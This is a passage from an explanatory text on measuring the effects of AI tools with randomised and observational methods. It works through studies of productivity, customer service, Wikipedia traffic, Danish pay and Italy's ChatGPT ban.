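METR's other recent evidence comes from a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). They typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Speed could rise more than value if people use AI for quick jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. METR warns that such answers may be too high, as they were in its first experiment. Its own staff, who know about that experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

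Kwa instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI sped up nothing else, a standard economic model implies that their total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as human-written code, the eightfold increase falls to about 4.4-fold after adjusting for length. With that adjustment, a version of the model that lets AI speed up unimportant code more than important code gives an increase in total output of between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above 2, but others at METR disagree.

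Outsiders will struggle to check such estimates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Averages that hide harm

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 business adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the control group received a standard business guide.

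The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the experiment gained just over 15%, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 3.5%, and a reader who saw only that figure might miss the harm to the struggling businesses.

Otis and colleagues attribute the gap to which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out. They found that differences in the questions owners asked, or in the advice they received, did not explain it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers describe the owner's judgment as the deciding factor. Scoring the adviser's answers offline could not have detected this harm, because similar advice helped one group and hurt the other.

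The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence that judgment explains the difference. The researchers randomised access to the adviser within each group, so they could fairly compare owners who had it with owners who didn't. For example, businesses that start badly often recover on their own, but they do so with or without an adviser. The researchers did not randomise judgment, however, and owners with better judgment may also have had more money or more experienced staff, which could explain the difference instead.

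AI assistance can leave strong performers worse off. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Alibaba gave a random group of agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings. The number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

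Agents who had been in the top fifth for customer ratings became faster too, but their ratings fell and more of their customers had to come back. A company that tracked only speed would have missed this decline. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when the best agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply in its later stages. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted routines that had worked well.

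Less experienced developers gained more in the Copilot trials, as did weaker agents at Alibaba, but in Kenya the tool hurt weaker performers. The type of work may explain the difference. Customer service agents follow fairly standard procedures, whereas a business owner has to decide which of many plausible ideas to try. Three settings are too few to establish such a rule, so an employer can't assume it knows in advance whom a tool will hurt.

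Researchers can look for such losses by grouping people by something recorded before the lottery, such as past sales. Grouping them by how they used the AI is much less reliable, because the control group has no matching users to compare them with. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an AI has no effect on anyone, a researcher who tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one.

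A few firms with very large gains can also dominate an average. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the firms received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

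| Outcome | Firms with the extra information, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ways of using AI that they discovered | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Because both groups had AI, the experiment estimates the effect of knowing where to use it, not the effect of having it. It is a kind of encouragement design, but dividing the revenue gain by the number of extra uses of AI would be risky, because advice about reorganising a company might raise revenue even if the company didn't use AI more.

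The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and large gains at a few firms can raise the average substantially even if most firms gain nothing. Suppose nine out of ten firms earn $10,000 with or without the information, while the information raises the tenth firm's revenue from $50,000 to $176,000. Average revenue rises from $14,000 to $26,600, which is 1.9 times as high. It would still be about 1.8 times as high if the other nine firms each lost a tenth of their revenue.

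## Comparing users with non-users when nothing was randomised

Most organisations adopt AI without randomising who gets it. Users choose the system themselves, or their managers choose for them, before anyone tries to measure its effect. An analyst can still compare users with non-users who look similar in the available data, or compare how the two groups changed after the AI was introduced. Both methods are cheap and can cover millions of people, but each depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test.

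### Adjusting for recorded differences

Let X stand for everything the analyst knows about a person from before they had the AI, such as their job, experience and past output. As before, Z is 1 for users and 0 for non-users. Adjusting for X gives the right answer under two conditions:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ Z given X |
| Overlap | 0 < P(Z = 1 given X) < 1 for every X |

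The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone uses the AI is unrelated to how they would fare with it or without it. Overlap means that every kind of person includes some users and some non-users. It often fails once a tool has spread to nearly everyone. If all experienced agents use an assistant, for example, there are no experienced non-users to compare them with. Analysts can check overlap in their data, but not unconfoundedness, which concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

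If both conditions hold, the average effect is the difference in outcomes between users and non-users of the same kind, averaged over all kinds of people. One way to calculate it is to weight people using the propensity score, their probability of using the AI given X. In the earlier example of 1,000 support agents, the assistant slowed every user by 2 complaints a day. Experienced agents had an 80% chance of using it and new agents a 20% chance. The analyst weights each user by 1 divided by their score, so 400 experienced users count as 500 (400 / 0.8) and 100 new users also count as 500 (100 / 0.2). Each non-user is weighted by 1 divided by (1 − their score), which also gives 500 of each kind. The weighted averages are 23 complaints a day for users and 25 for non-users, so the estimate is −2, which matches the true effect.

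Analysts can also match each user with a non-user who has a similar score, or build a model that predicts outcomes from X. Doubly robust methods combine an outcome model with the scores, and are accurate in large samples if either the model or the scores are correct. Machine learning can fit both when there are thousands of characteristics.

Unrecorded differences still bias the result. Suppose that, at each level of experience, the more motivated agents use the assistant, and that even without it they would have resolved 3 more complaints a day than the others. Adjusting for experience then gives an estimated effect of +1 (the true effect of −2, plus 3), so the harmful assistant still seems to help. The bias can also make a product look more harmful than it is. If lonely people are more likely to use a companion chatbot, its users will be lonelier than other people even if it has no effect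 on them.

### A Windows feature released in two ways

Researchers can judge how well adjustment works by comparing its results with those of a randomised experiment. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) does this for a Windows feature that Microsoft released in two ways. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 devices. In a separate sample of about 445,000 similar devices, the owners of 4.5% had already switched it on themselves. Young and Dillon, who both work at Microsoft, do not disclose what the feature was, so it may not have involved AI, but any optional feature raises the same selection problem.

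They studied one outcome the feature was meant to change and one general measure of device performance, where a side effect might appear. It is not possible to tell from the data whether a rise in either is good or bad.

People who opted in were heavier users. Their devices were in use for an average of 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. For the general measure, the estimated effects were:

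| | All devices | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in sample, raw difference | 1.208 | 0.552 |
| Opt-in sample, adjusted | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| Experiment, raw difference | 0.433 | 0.309 |
| Experiment, adjusted | 0.205 | 0.210 |

Trimming enforces overlap by dropping devices that were almost certain to have the feature on or almost certain to have it off. In this case, it dropped devices of the second kind, which made up 32% of the opt-in sample. The raw comparison of all devices made the side effect look nearly six times as large as it was. Trimming and adjustment together gave almost exactly the experimental result.

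The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the experimental figure of 0.210 is also adjusted. The devices that received the feature in the experiment were not quite a random sample. Of these, 11.5% belonged to people who rarely used their device, compared with 15.2% of the rest, and chance would almost never produce such a gap with more than 11,000 treated devices. Young and Dillon still consider the groups balanced by the usual rule of thumb. The 95% interval for the adjusted opt-in estimate, about 0.10 to 0.32, also includes the raw experimental difference.

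The result also depended on careful modelling. Some flexible models did no better than the raw comparison until the researchers tuned them. An untuned random forest, a common machine learning method, gave an estimate of −55 because its weights were unstable.

For the targeted outcome, adjustment barely improved on the raw comparison. In the best estimate from the opt-in sample, the feature made the outcome 54% less likely, compared with 43% in the experiment. Young and Dillon suspect that the data lacked some characteristic that affected both adoption and this outcome. Microsoft's analysts use a standard set of characteristics for many purposes, and it may suit general performance better than one specific problem. The feature's true effect may also have differed between the samples. The feature had been available for months, so some opt-in devices had probably used it for much longer than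 those in the experiment, and its effect may grow with time.

The estimate for the targeted outcome was incorrect, but it passed a common sensitivity test. The test calculates how strongly an unrecorded characteristic would have to be related to both adoption and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For the targeted outcome, the characteristic would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both. For the side effect, where the estimate was correct, 1.3% would be enough. Without the experiment, an analyst using this test would therefore have had more confidence in the incorrect estimate than in the correct one.

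The test compares the estimate with zero. The feature's estimated effect on its target was so large that no plausible omission could have created all of it, but an omission could still inflate it by a quarter. Young and Dillon recommend testing against other values too, such as the cost of the treatment. Someone worried about harm could ask how strong an omission would have to be to hide the largest harm they are willing to accept.

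The recorded characteristics barely predicted the targeted outcome, which was a better warning. When the best model compared two devices with the feature, one that had the outcome and one that didn't, it ranked the first higher only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The opt-in data were more useful for finding out which devices the feature affected most. Young and Dillon grouped the devices by technical specification, manufacturer and use. The groups ranked in the same order by size of effect in both samples, although the opt-in data overstated the effect in every group. Such data might therefore help an analyst find the people a system harms most, even when the estimated size of the harm is wrong.

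### When an algorithm chooses who is exposed

Facebook's advertising experiments are a harder test, because an algorithm decides who sees each advert and favours people likely to respond. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 experiments from 2015. In half of them, adjusted comparisons got the percentage increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three, whichever method the researchers used.

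*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded characteristics. Each experiment had a randomly chosen control group who never saw the advert. The researchers set that group aside, as if the campaign had run without one, and compared people who had seen the advert with people who were eligible to see it but had not. They then checked the result against the experiment's.

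They expressed each effect as a lift, which is the effect divided by the response rate the same people would have had without the advert. If 2.1% of those who saw an advert bought the product and 2.0% would have bought it anyway, the lift is 5%. The median lifts were:

| Stage of purchase | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
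| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning, a doubly robust method, did better than matching, but its estimates still differed significantly from the experiment's for 75% of the 1,673 outcomes. Although adjustment usually reduced the selection bias, double machine learning removed at least 80% of it for only 20% to 42% of outcomes, depending on the stage, and made the estimate worse for about a fifth.

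Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advert, and the result depends on details of that moment that it does not normally keep. Thousands of other facts about each person could not make up for these missing details. The errors were smaller when few people would have responded without the advert, and when campaigns sought new customers instead of people who had already shown interest, but they were still large in these cases.

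The number of recorded characteristics is therefore a poor guide to whether adjustment will work. The Windows data had far fewer, but they included how heavily people used their devices, which was strongly related to opting in. When software determines where an AI feature appears, the problem is more like Facebook's. Google, for example, shows AI Overviews on only some searches, and click rates would differ between those searches and the rest even without the Overviews. An analyst would need a record of the information behind each decision, which outsiders rarely have.

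### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences allows users and non-users to start at different levels. It compares their changes:

effect = (users' average after − users' average before) − (non-users' average after − non-users' average before)

Suppose a team's output rises from 24 to 25 complaints a day after it gets an AI assistant, while output in a team without one rises from 20 to 23. The estimated effect is the first team's change minus the second's, which is 1 − 3, or −2 complaints a day. Looking only at the first team would show an improvement of 1, and comparing the two teams only afterwards would show an advantage of 2.

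The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | Z = 1] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | Z = 0]

Comparing how much each group changed over time removes lasting differences between them, such as talent, but not differences in how fast they were already improving. If managers give an assistant first to teams that are learning quickly, the estimated effect will include progress those teams would have made anyway. Analysts usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the AI arrived, but the groups can still diverge at launch for some other reason.

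Researchers can compare users with non-users when a company rolls out an AI tool, when a tool launches in one country, or when a government bans one, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. The best-known workplace example is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. They estimated that access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

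Staged rollouts need care because teams that already have the AI can end up as the comparison group for teams that have just received it. In the invented example below, the assistant adds 1 complaint a day for each team in its first month of use, and 4 a day by the second month because agents have lost practice.

| Complaints resolved per day | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 19 (with AI) | 16 (with AI) |
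| Team B | 20 | 20 | 19 (with AI) |

Between months 1 and 2, team A falls by 1 and team B does not change, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of −1. Between months 2 and 3, team B gets the assistant and falls by 1, but team A falls by 3 because the assistant's harm to team A is growing. Using team A as the comparison gives −1 − (−3), or +2. The standard regression, with a fixed level for each team and each month, averages the two comparisons and estimates a gain of 0.5 complaints a day, even though the assistant harmed everyone who used it.

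The negative weights in stepped-wedge trials have the same cause. Comparing new users only with teams that don't have the AI yet fixes the problem, but every team has it in month 3, so we can't estimate the more serious harm.

### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used difference-in-differences to estimate how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google began testing the summaries in the United States on 22 March 2024 and launched them for all American users on 15 May. It extended them to India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil on 15 August. Wikipedia's public data record the language of each article but not the reader's country, so the researchers treated 52,262 English articles as exposed and compared them with the Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese versions of the same articles.

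They compared the 146 days before 22 March with the 146 days after. Their main estimate is that each English article lost about 221 views a day, or 15%. The average daily views behind it are as follows, with the four comparison languages pooled according to their number of articles:

| | Before | After | Change in views | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English articles | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
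| Articles in the other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

Views fell by similar percentages in both groups, but the typical English article started with nearly ten times as many. The estimate therefore depends on what "the same change" means in the parallel-trends assumption:

| Assumed change in English views without AI Overviews | Expected views per day | Actual views per day | Estimated effect |
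|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of views as in the other languages (−21) | 1,438 | 1,216 | −221, or about −15% |
| The same percentage as in the other languages (−13.5%) | 1,261 | 1,216 | −45, or about −3.6% |

In the web appendix, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report a fall of 3.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%, from a multiplicative model, which assumes parallel percentage changes. Another version, which uses logarithms and gives popular articles more weight, shows a fall of 8.1%. The researchers present both as support for their main result because the effect is still negative and statistically significant, but a loss of 3.5% would matter much less to a publisher than a loss of 15%.

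They give three reasons for counting views. Publishers earn money from total views. Models that use logarithms can give too much influence to pages with very little traffic. They also cite work by McConnell showing that logarithms can reverse the sign of an estimate when the groups start at very different levels.

The first argument is a good reason to report the loss in views, but not to assume that an English article would otherwise have lost only as many views as a much less popular Hindi one. A percentage estimate can be converted into views, as in the table. The other arguments count against logarithms but not against the multiplicative model, which McConnell recommends as an alternative to counting views. The comparison also runs from autumn and winter into spring and summer, and large sites usually gain or lose more views with the seasons than small ones do. The percentage assumption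 is therefore more plausible.

It doesn't produce a precise answer either, because views changed so differently in the four comparison languages. They fell by 9% in Japanese, 10% in Portuguese, 27% in Indonesian and 38% in Hindi. English views fell by about 8% relative to Japanese and Portuguese, but rose by about 23% relative to Hindi and Indonesian. When the outcome is the number of views, either pair gives a loss of about 15%. This agreement is not reassuring, because the other languages have so few views that subtracting any change in them hardly alters the English before-and-after comparison.

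The evidence on trends before the launch is also inconclusive. English articles were then losing about half a view a day relative to the others (P = 0.068). The midpoints of the two periods are 146 days apart, so if that decline had continued, it would have produced about 73 of the 221 lost views, though Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan regard it as too small to matter. A second test gave a slope in the opposite direction, so the trend is very uncertain.

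Differences between topics give some support to the idea that readers were satisfied with summaries. The estimated loss was 20% for articles on culture, where a short answer is often enough, and 7% for science and technology. These figures also come from counting views, which may follow different seasonal patterns for different topics.

The fall of 38% to 40% in the experiment that hid AI Overviews is a different measure from the Wikipedia estimate, because it covers only clicks on searches that triggered a summary. The Wikipedia estimate covers every view of an English article, including views from outside the United States, from searches without a summary and from sources other than Google.

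A rough calculation converts the experiment's result into a fall in Wikipedia's total views. Industry estimates cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put search's share of Wikipedia's traffic at 70% to 80%. Suppose that 75% of views come from Google, 40% of readers are American and 42% of their searches trigger a summary, as in the experiment. A 38% fall in clicks on those searches would then reduce total views by 4.8% (0.75 × 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.38). If summaries appeared on only 18% of searches, as outside audits found, the reduction would be 2%. Wikipedia might lose a larger share of its clicks than other sites because the summaries do much the same job. Still, both results are closer to a loss of 3.5% than to one of 15%, so the experiment does not confirm the larger figure.

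### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how chatbots affected pay and working hours in 11 Danish occupations where they are especially useful, including software development, teaching and customer support. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces on whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged it. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

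In 2024, after adjusting for age, gender, experience and occupation, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers didn't. Users without such encouragement earned about 4% more. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT did, and comparing each worker's earnings with their own past earnings removed them.

In that comparison, the estimated effects on users' earnings and hours were close to zero, and the 95% intervals excluded average effects larger than 2% in either direction. These estimates subtracted a separate trend for users, whose earnings had been growing slightly faster even before chatbots. Without that correction, the month-by-month estimates excluded only effects above 3%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also had no detectable change in total hours, and the estimates again excluded changes larger than 2%.

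This null result is more informative than one from a small study, which might be compatible with both a large gain and a large loss. It makes it unlikely that, by the end of 2024, chatbots had raised or cut the pay of the typical Danish user in these occupations by 5%. But it doesn't rule out several kinds of harm.

For example, if one user in ten lost 15% of their earnings and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 1.5%, which Humlum and Vestergaard's study could not rule out. They found no significant effect on earnings among daily users, people who reported large time savings, or workers in any of the 11 occupations, but the intervals for individual occupations are much wider.

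The method also can't detect a change that affects users and non-users equally, because:

difference-in-differences estimate = effect on users − effect on non-users

If chatbots had cut everyone's pay by 5%, the estimate would be zero, because it compares users with non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and looked for signs of it in other data. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of Denmark's total earnings and hours, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. Both findings make a large common effect less likely, although workers may not know whether chatbots slowed their pay growth.

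The comparison of individual users with non-users also leaves out people who had lost their jobs by June 2024, because Humlum and Vestergaard sampled workers who were employed in these occupations at that time. To cover those people, the researchers also followed everyone who had worked at the same workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. This wider group's hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't.

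The study used the same approach to examine early-career jobs, which had declined in several of the 11 occupations, as they had in the United States. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The intervals exclude a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career staff there. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total decline of 0.6 points. That calculation doesn't cover employers who hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to replace beginners later, whether or not those employers had adopted AI.

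One outcome that did change was hours worked in a person's latest occupation. By December 2024, these had risen among chatbot users by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which indicates that more users had recently changed occupation. The result suggests that the study could detect a moderate effect, but it is unclear whether chatbot use caused the moves. Chatbots may help people enter new occupations, or people in an unfamiliar job may be more likely to use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both possibilities, and they asked about chatbot use only after many of the moves had happened.

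Earnings and hours also miss changes in the work itself. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools reported new tasks, such as checking AI output. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said chatbots had given them extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. The study counts these teachers as non-users, and the extra work may not appear in their pay or recorded hours.

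## Using synthetic controls, bans and outages

When an AI system reaches a whole country or region at once, there is only one treated unit, and there may be no other place with a similar enough trend for difference-in-differences. The synthetic control method builds a better comparison by averaging several untreated places.

### Building a synthetic control

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), used the method to study Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Their donor pool, the set of untreated units that may contribute to the average, contained 38 states. They left out four states that had started large tobacco control programmes of their own, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia.

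They then looked for the weighted average of those states that best matched California before the law. If unit 1 is the treated one, the method chooses weights w_j for the others that minimise

Σ_h v_h (X_h1 − Σ_j w_j X_hj)², with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

X_hj is the pre-treatment value of characteristic h, such as cigarette sales in 1980, in unit j, and v_h is the importance of matching that characteristic. The best match was a mixture of Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah, and the other 33 states had a weight of zero.

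| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

The estimated effect in each later year is the outcome in the real place minus the outcome in the synthetic one, Y_1t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt. By 2000, annual cigarette sales per person were about 26 packs lower in California than in synthetic California.

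In an invented example, a region called North gives all its residents an AI service for medical advice at the start of the fourth quarter. The outcome is avoidable hospital admissions, meaning those that earlier treatment would have prevented.

| Avoidable admissions per 100,000 residents | Weight | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 (after launch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 42 |
| West | 0.3 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
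| South | 0.2 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Synthetic North | | 48 | 51 | 55 | 54 |
| North | | 48 | 51 | 55 | 60 |

In the first quarter, for instance, synthetic North is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 48. Synthetic North matches North's admissions exactly before the launch, and afterwards North has 6 more admissions than synthetic North. In the fourth quarter, the difference between North and the simple average of the three regions is 2.7.

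The restrictions on the weights keep the synthetic unit within the range of the real ones. In *Using Synthetic Controls*, Abadie (2021) used a regression without these restrictions to estimate how West Germany's economy would have developed without reunification. Four countries had negative weights, so a richer Greece lowered the estimate for West Germany. He also points out that the weights depend only on data from before the treatment. A health service could therefore publish them before it launches an AI system, which would prevent anyone from later picking the comparison with the most convenient answer.

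The method can also handle some differences that defeat difference-in-differences. Abadie and colleagues write the outcome without treatment as:

Y_it(0) = δ_t + θ_t Z_i + λ_t μ_i + ε_it

Here δ_t is a change that affects every unit, Z_i is a unit's recorded characteristics, μ_i is its unrecorded ones and ε_it is noise. The coefficients θ_t and λ_t describe how much Z_i and μ_i, respectively, matter in period t. Difference-in-differences removes μ_i only if λ_t never changes, which is one way to get parallel trends. But λ_t may change with the seasons. For example, a region with many elderly residents may have far more admissions in winter than in summer. If a synthetic region has matched the real one through many winters and summers, it probably has a similar μ_i, even though nobody recorded it.

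### Testing the result with placebos

An ordinary standard error is of little use when only one unit is treated. It measures how precisely the analyst knows each region's admissions, which may be known exactly, but not how well synthetic North approximates what North's admissions would have been without the treatment. Abadie and colleagues therefore pretend that each untreated unit was treated, build a synthetic version of it from the others, and record the gap between the actual and synthetic outcomes. If the treatment had no effect, the treated unit's gap should not stand out from these placebo gaps.

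The P value is the share of all units, including the treated one, with a gap at least as large as the treated unit's. With 38 comparison states, the smallest possible P value is 1/39, or about 0.026. With three comparison regions it is 1/4, so the example could not provide strong evidence, however many admissions North had. An analyst needs at least 19 comparison units to get a P value as low as 0.05.

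Placebo gaps can be large just because the match was poor. The best synthetic version of East is South alone, and East has 18 fewer admissions than South in the fourth quarter, but the two also differed by 10 to 16 in earlier quarters. Analysts therefore often divide each unit's gap after the launch by its typical gap before it.

### When the method fails

A good match is less convincing when it covers only a short history. The example had two freely adjustable weights and only three numbers to match, so the match could be a coincidence. Abadie and colleagues, by contrast, had 19 years of data from before the law. Noise causes a similar problem because the weights may fit random ups and downs that won't recur. Abadie warns that small effects are hard to distinguish from other shocks to a single place. A synthetic control is therefore unlikely to detect a rare side effect of an AI system in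 national statistics.

When no mixture of untreated units resembles the treated one, Abadie and colleagues advise against using synthetic controls. Even a close match can mislead if it averages very different places. For example, the average of a region with a very young population and one with a very old population may not behave like a region where most people are middle-aged.

Comparison units may also get the AI. If West bought the same service in the fourth quarter and also had 6 extra admissions, synthetic North would rise by 1.8 (0.3 × 6) and the estimated harm would fall from 6 to 4.2. Another event at the same time would also bias the estimate. For example, if a flu outbreak hit only North in the fourth quarter, the AI's estimated effect would include the admissions caused by flu. If people changed their behaviour before the official launch, perhaps during a pilot, the analyst should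 move the start date to before the change.

Synthetic difference-in-differences doesn't require the comparison group to match the treated unit's level of the outcome. It weights the untreated units so that their combined trend is parallel to the treated unit's, then subtracts the lasting difference between them. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that most resemble the period after the launch. Suppose North had 20 more admissions in every quarter (68, 71, 75 and 80). No weighted average of the other regions could match those numbers, so an ordinary synthetic control would fail. With the same region weights and equal weights for the three earlier quarters, North's admissions rise by 8.67 from their earlier average and the comparison group's by 2.67, so the estimate is again 6. The method still needs untreated units, and an outbreak that hit only North would still bias the estimate.

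A worldwide launch leaves hardly any untreated units. OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world at once in November 2022. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access. No mixture of these countries is likely to resemble France, and some of their residents could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. Researchers could compare countries with heavy and light AI use, but that brings back selection bias. A ban in one country is more useful because the countries that keep the AI can serve as the comparison group.

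### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority found that it had violated privacy law. Access returned on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban makes a good natural experiment because the authority gave no warning and acted over privacy rather than anything happening in the Italian economy. GPT-4 had been released less than three weeks before the ban, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They are more useful for testing how reliably such an event can measure an effect.

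Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated the ban's effect on these workarounds with a generalised synthetic control, which models the trends that countries share instead of restricting the weights. They used data on 25 EU countries for the 15 working days before the ban and the 5 after it began. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point index, and over the whole week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, which help people reach blocked websites anonymously, rose by about 9%. Use of ordinary Tor connections, which are easier to block, didn't measurably change.

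These figures mean that comparing Italy with other countries estimates the effect of the ban, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing access to ChatGPT. They don't show how many people regained access.

### Three conflicting results from GitHub

Three papers have used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. All three used difference-in-differences. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed the programmers for much longer than either of Kreitmeir and Raschky's papers did.

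| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, including the comparison group | 8,193 | 36,374 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for the main result | Two working days before the ban and two during it | Two working days before the ban and two during it | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after |
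| Main outcome | Whether a user published a software release that day | Whether a user produced any output that day, such as a code change | Number of new projects, code changes and pull requests per week |
| Effect of the ban | About −50%, only among users who listed an organisation | About +10% for less experienced users, no clear effect for others | −6.4% overall, −15.2% for novices |

The 50% fall is estimated from very few releases. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, and such users normally published a release on 2.4% of days. That is about 46 releases over two working days, so the ban would have prevented or delayed about 23. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of 9% to 91% for the fall. Broader measures of these users' activity didn't change significantly, and the fall in releases had disappeared by the next three working days in the analysis. Some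 programmers may just have published their software a few days late.

The 2024 paper replaced the earlier one. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested releases again on all users in the larger sample, whether or not they listed an organisation, and describe the result as confirming their earlier finding. However, the estimated fall of 0.17 percentage points is much smaller than the original 1.2 points, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.39 points to a rise of 0.05.

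In their new main result, less experienced users (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) became more likely to produce output once ChatGPT was unavailable. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT had been slowing them down. Experienced users were less likely to close issues (reports of bugs or other tasks) over the first four working days without it, which suggests that ChatGPT had helped them with debugging.

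But the gain came mostly from a fall in the comparison countries. The share of less experienced users producing something on a given day fell by 1.9 percentage points in Austria, France and Spain, and rose by only 0.5 points in Italy. Easter, which was on 9 April that year, may explain part of the fall. Schools in Spain and Austria usually close for the whole week before Easter, whereas Italian schools tend to close only for the last few days, and many new GitHub users are probably students. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no change in creating wiki pages or making projects public, two activities for which ChatGPT is little use, but a holiday might affect everyday coding more than these.

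Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for novices, defined as the quarter of users with the newest accounts. They argue that a study of a few days misses the slower cycle of designing, writing and testing software. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week of the ban is already a fall of 7.9%. The estimates for the next three weeks were falls of 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, with no steady trend.

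The studies' different outcome measures don't fully explain the conflict either. When Kreitmeir and Raschky counted code changes, less experienced Italians still appeared to gain. The samples and comparison countries also differed, and Bonabi and colleagues matched Italians with similar foreign users and adjusted for working days. Comparing Italy only with France, which is in all three comparison groups, would help show how much the choice of countries matters.

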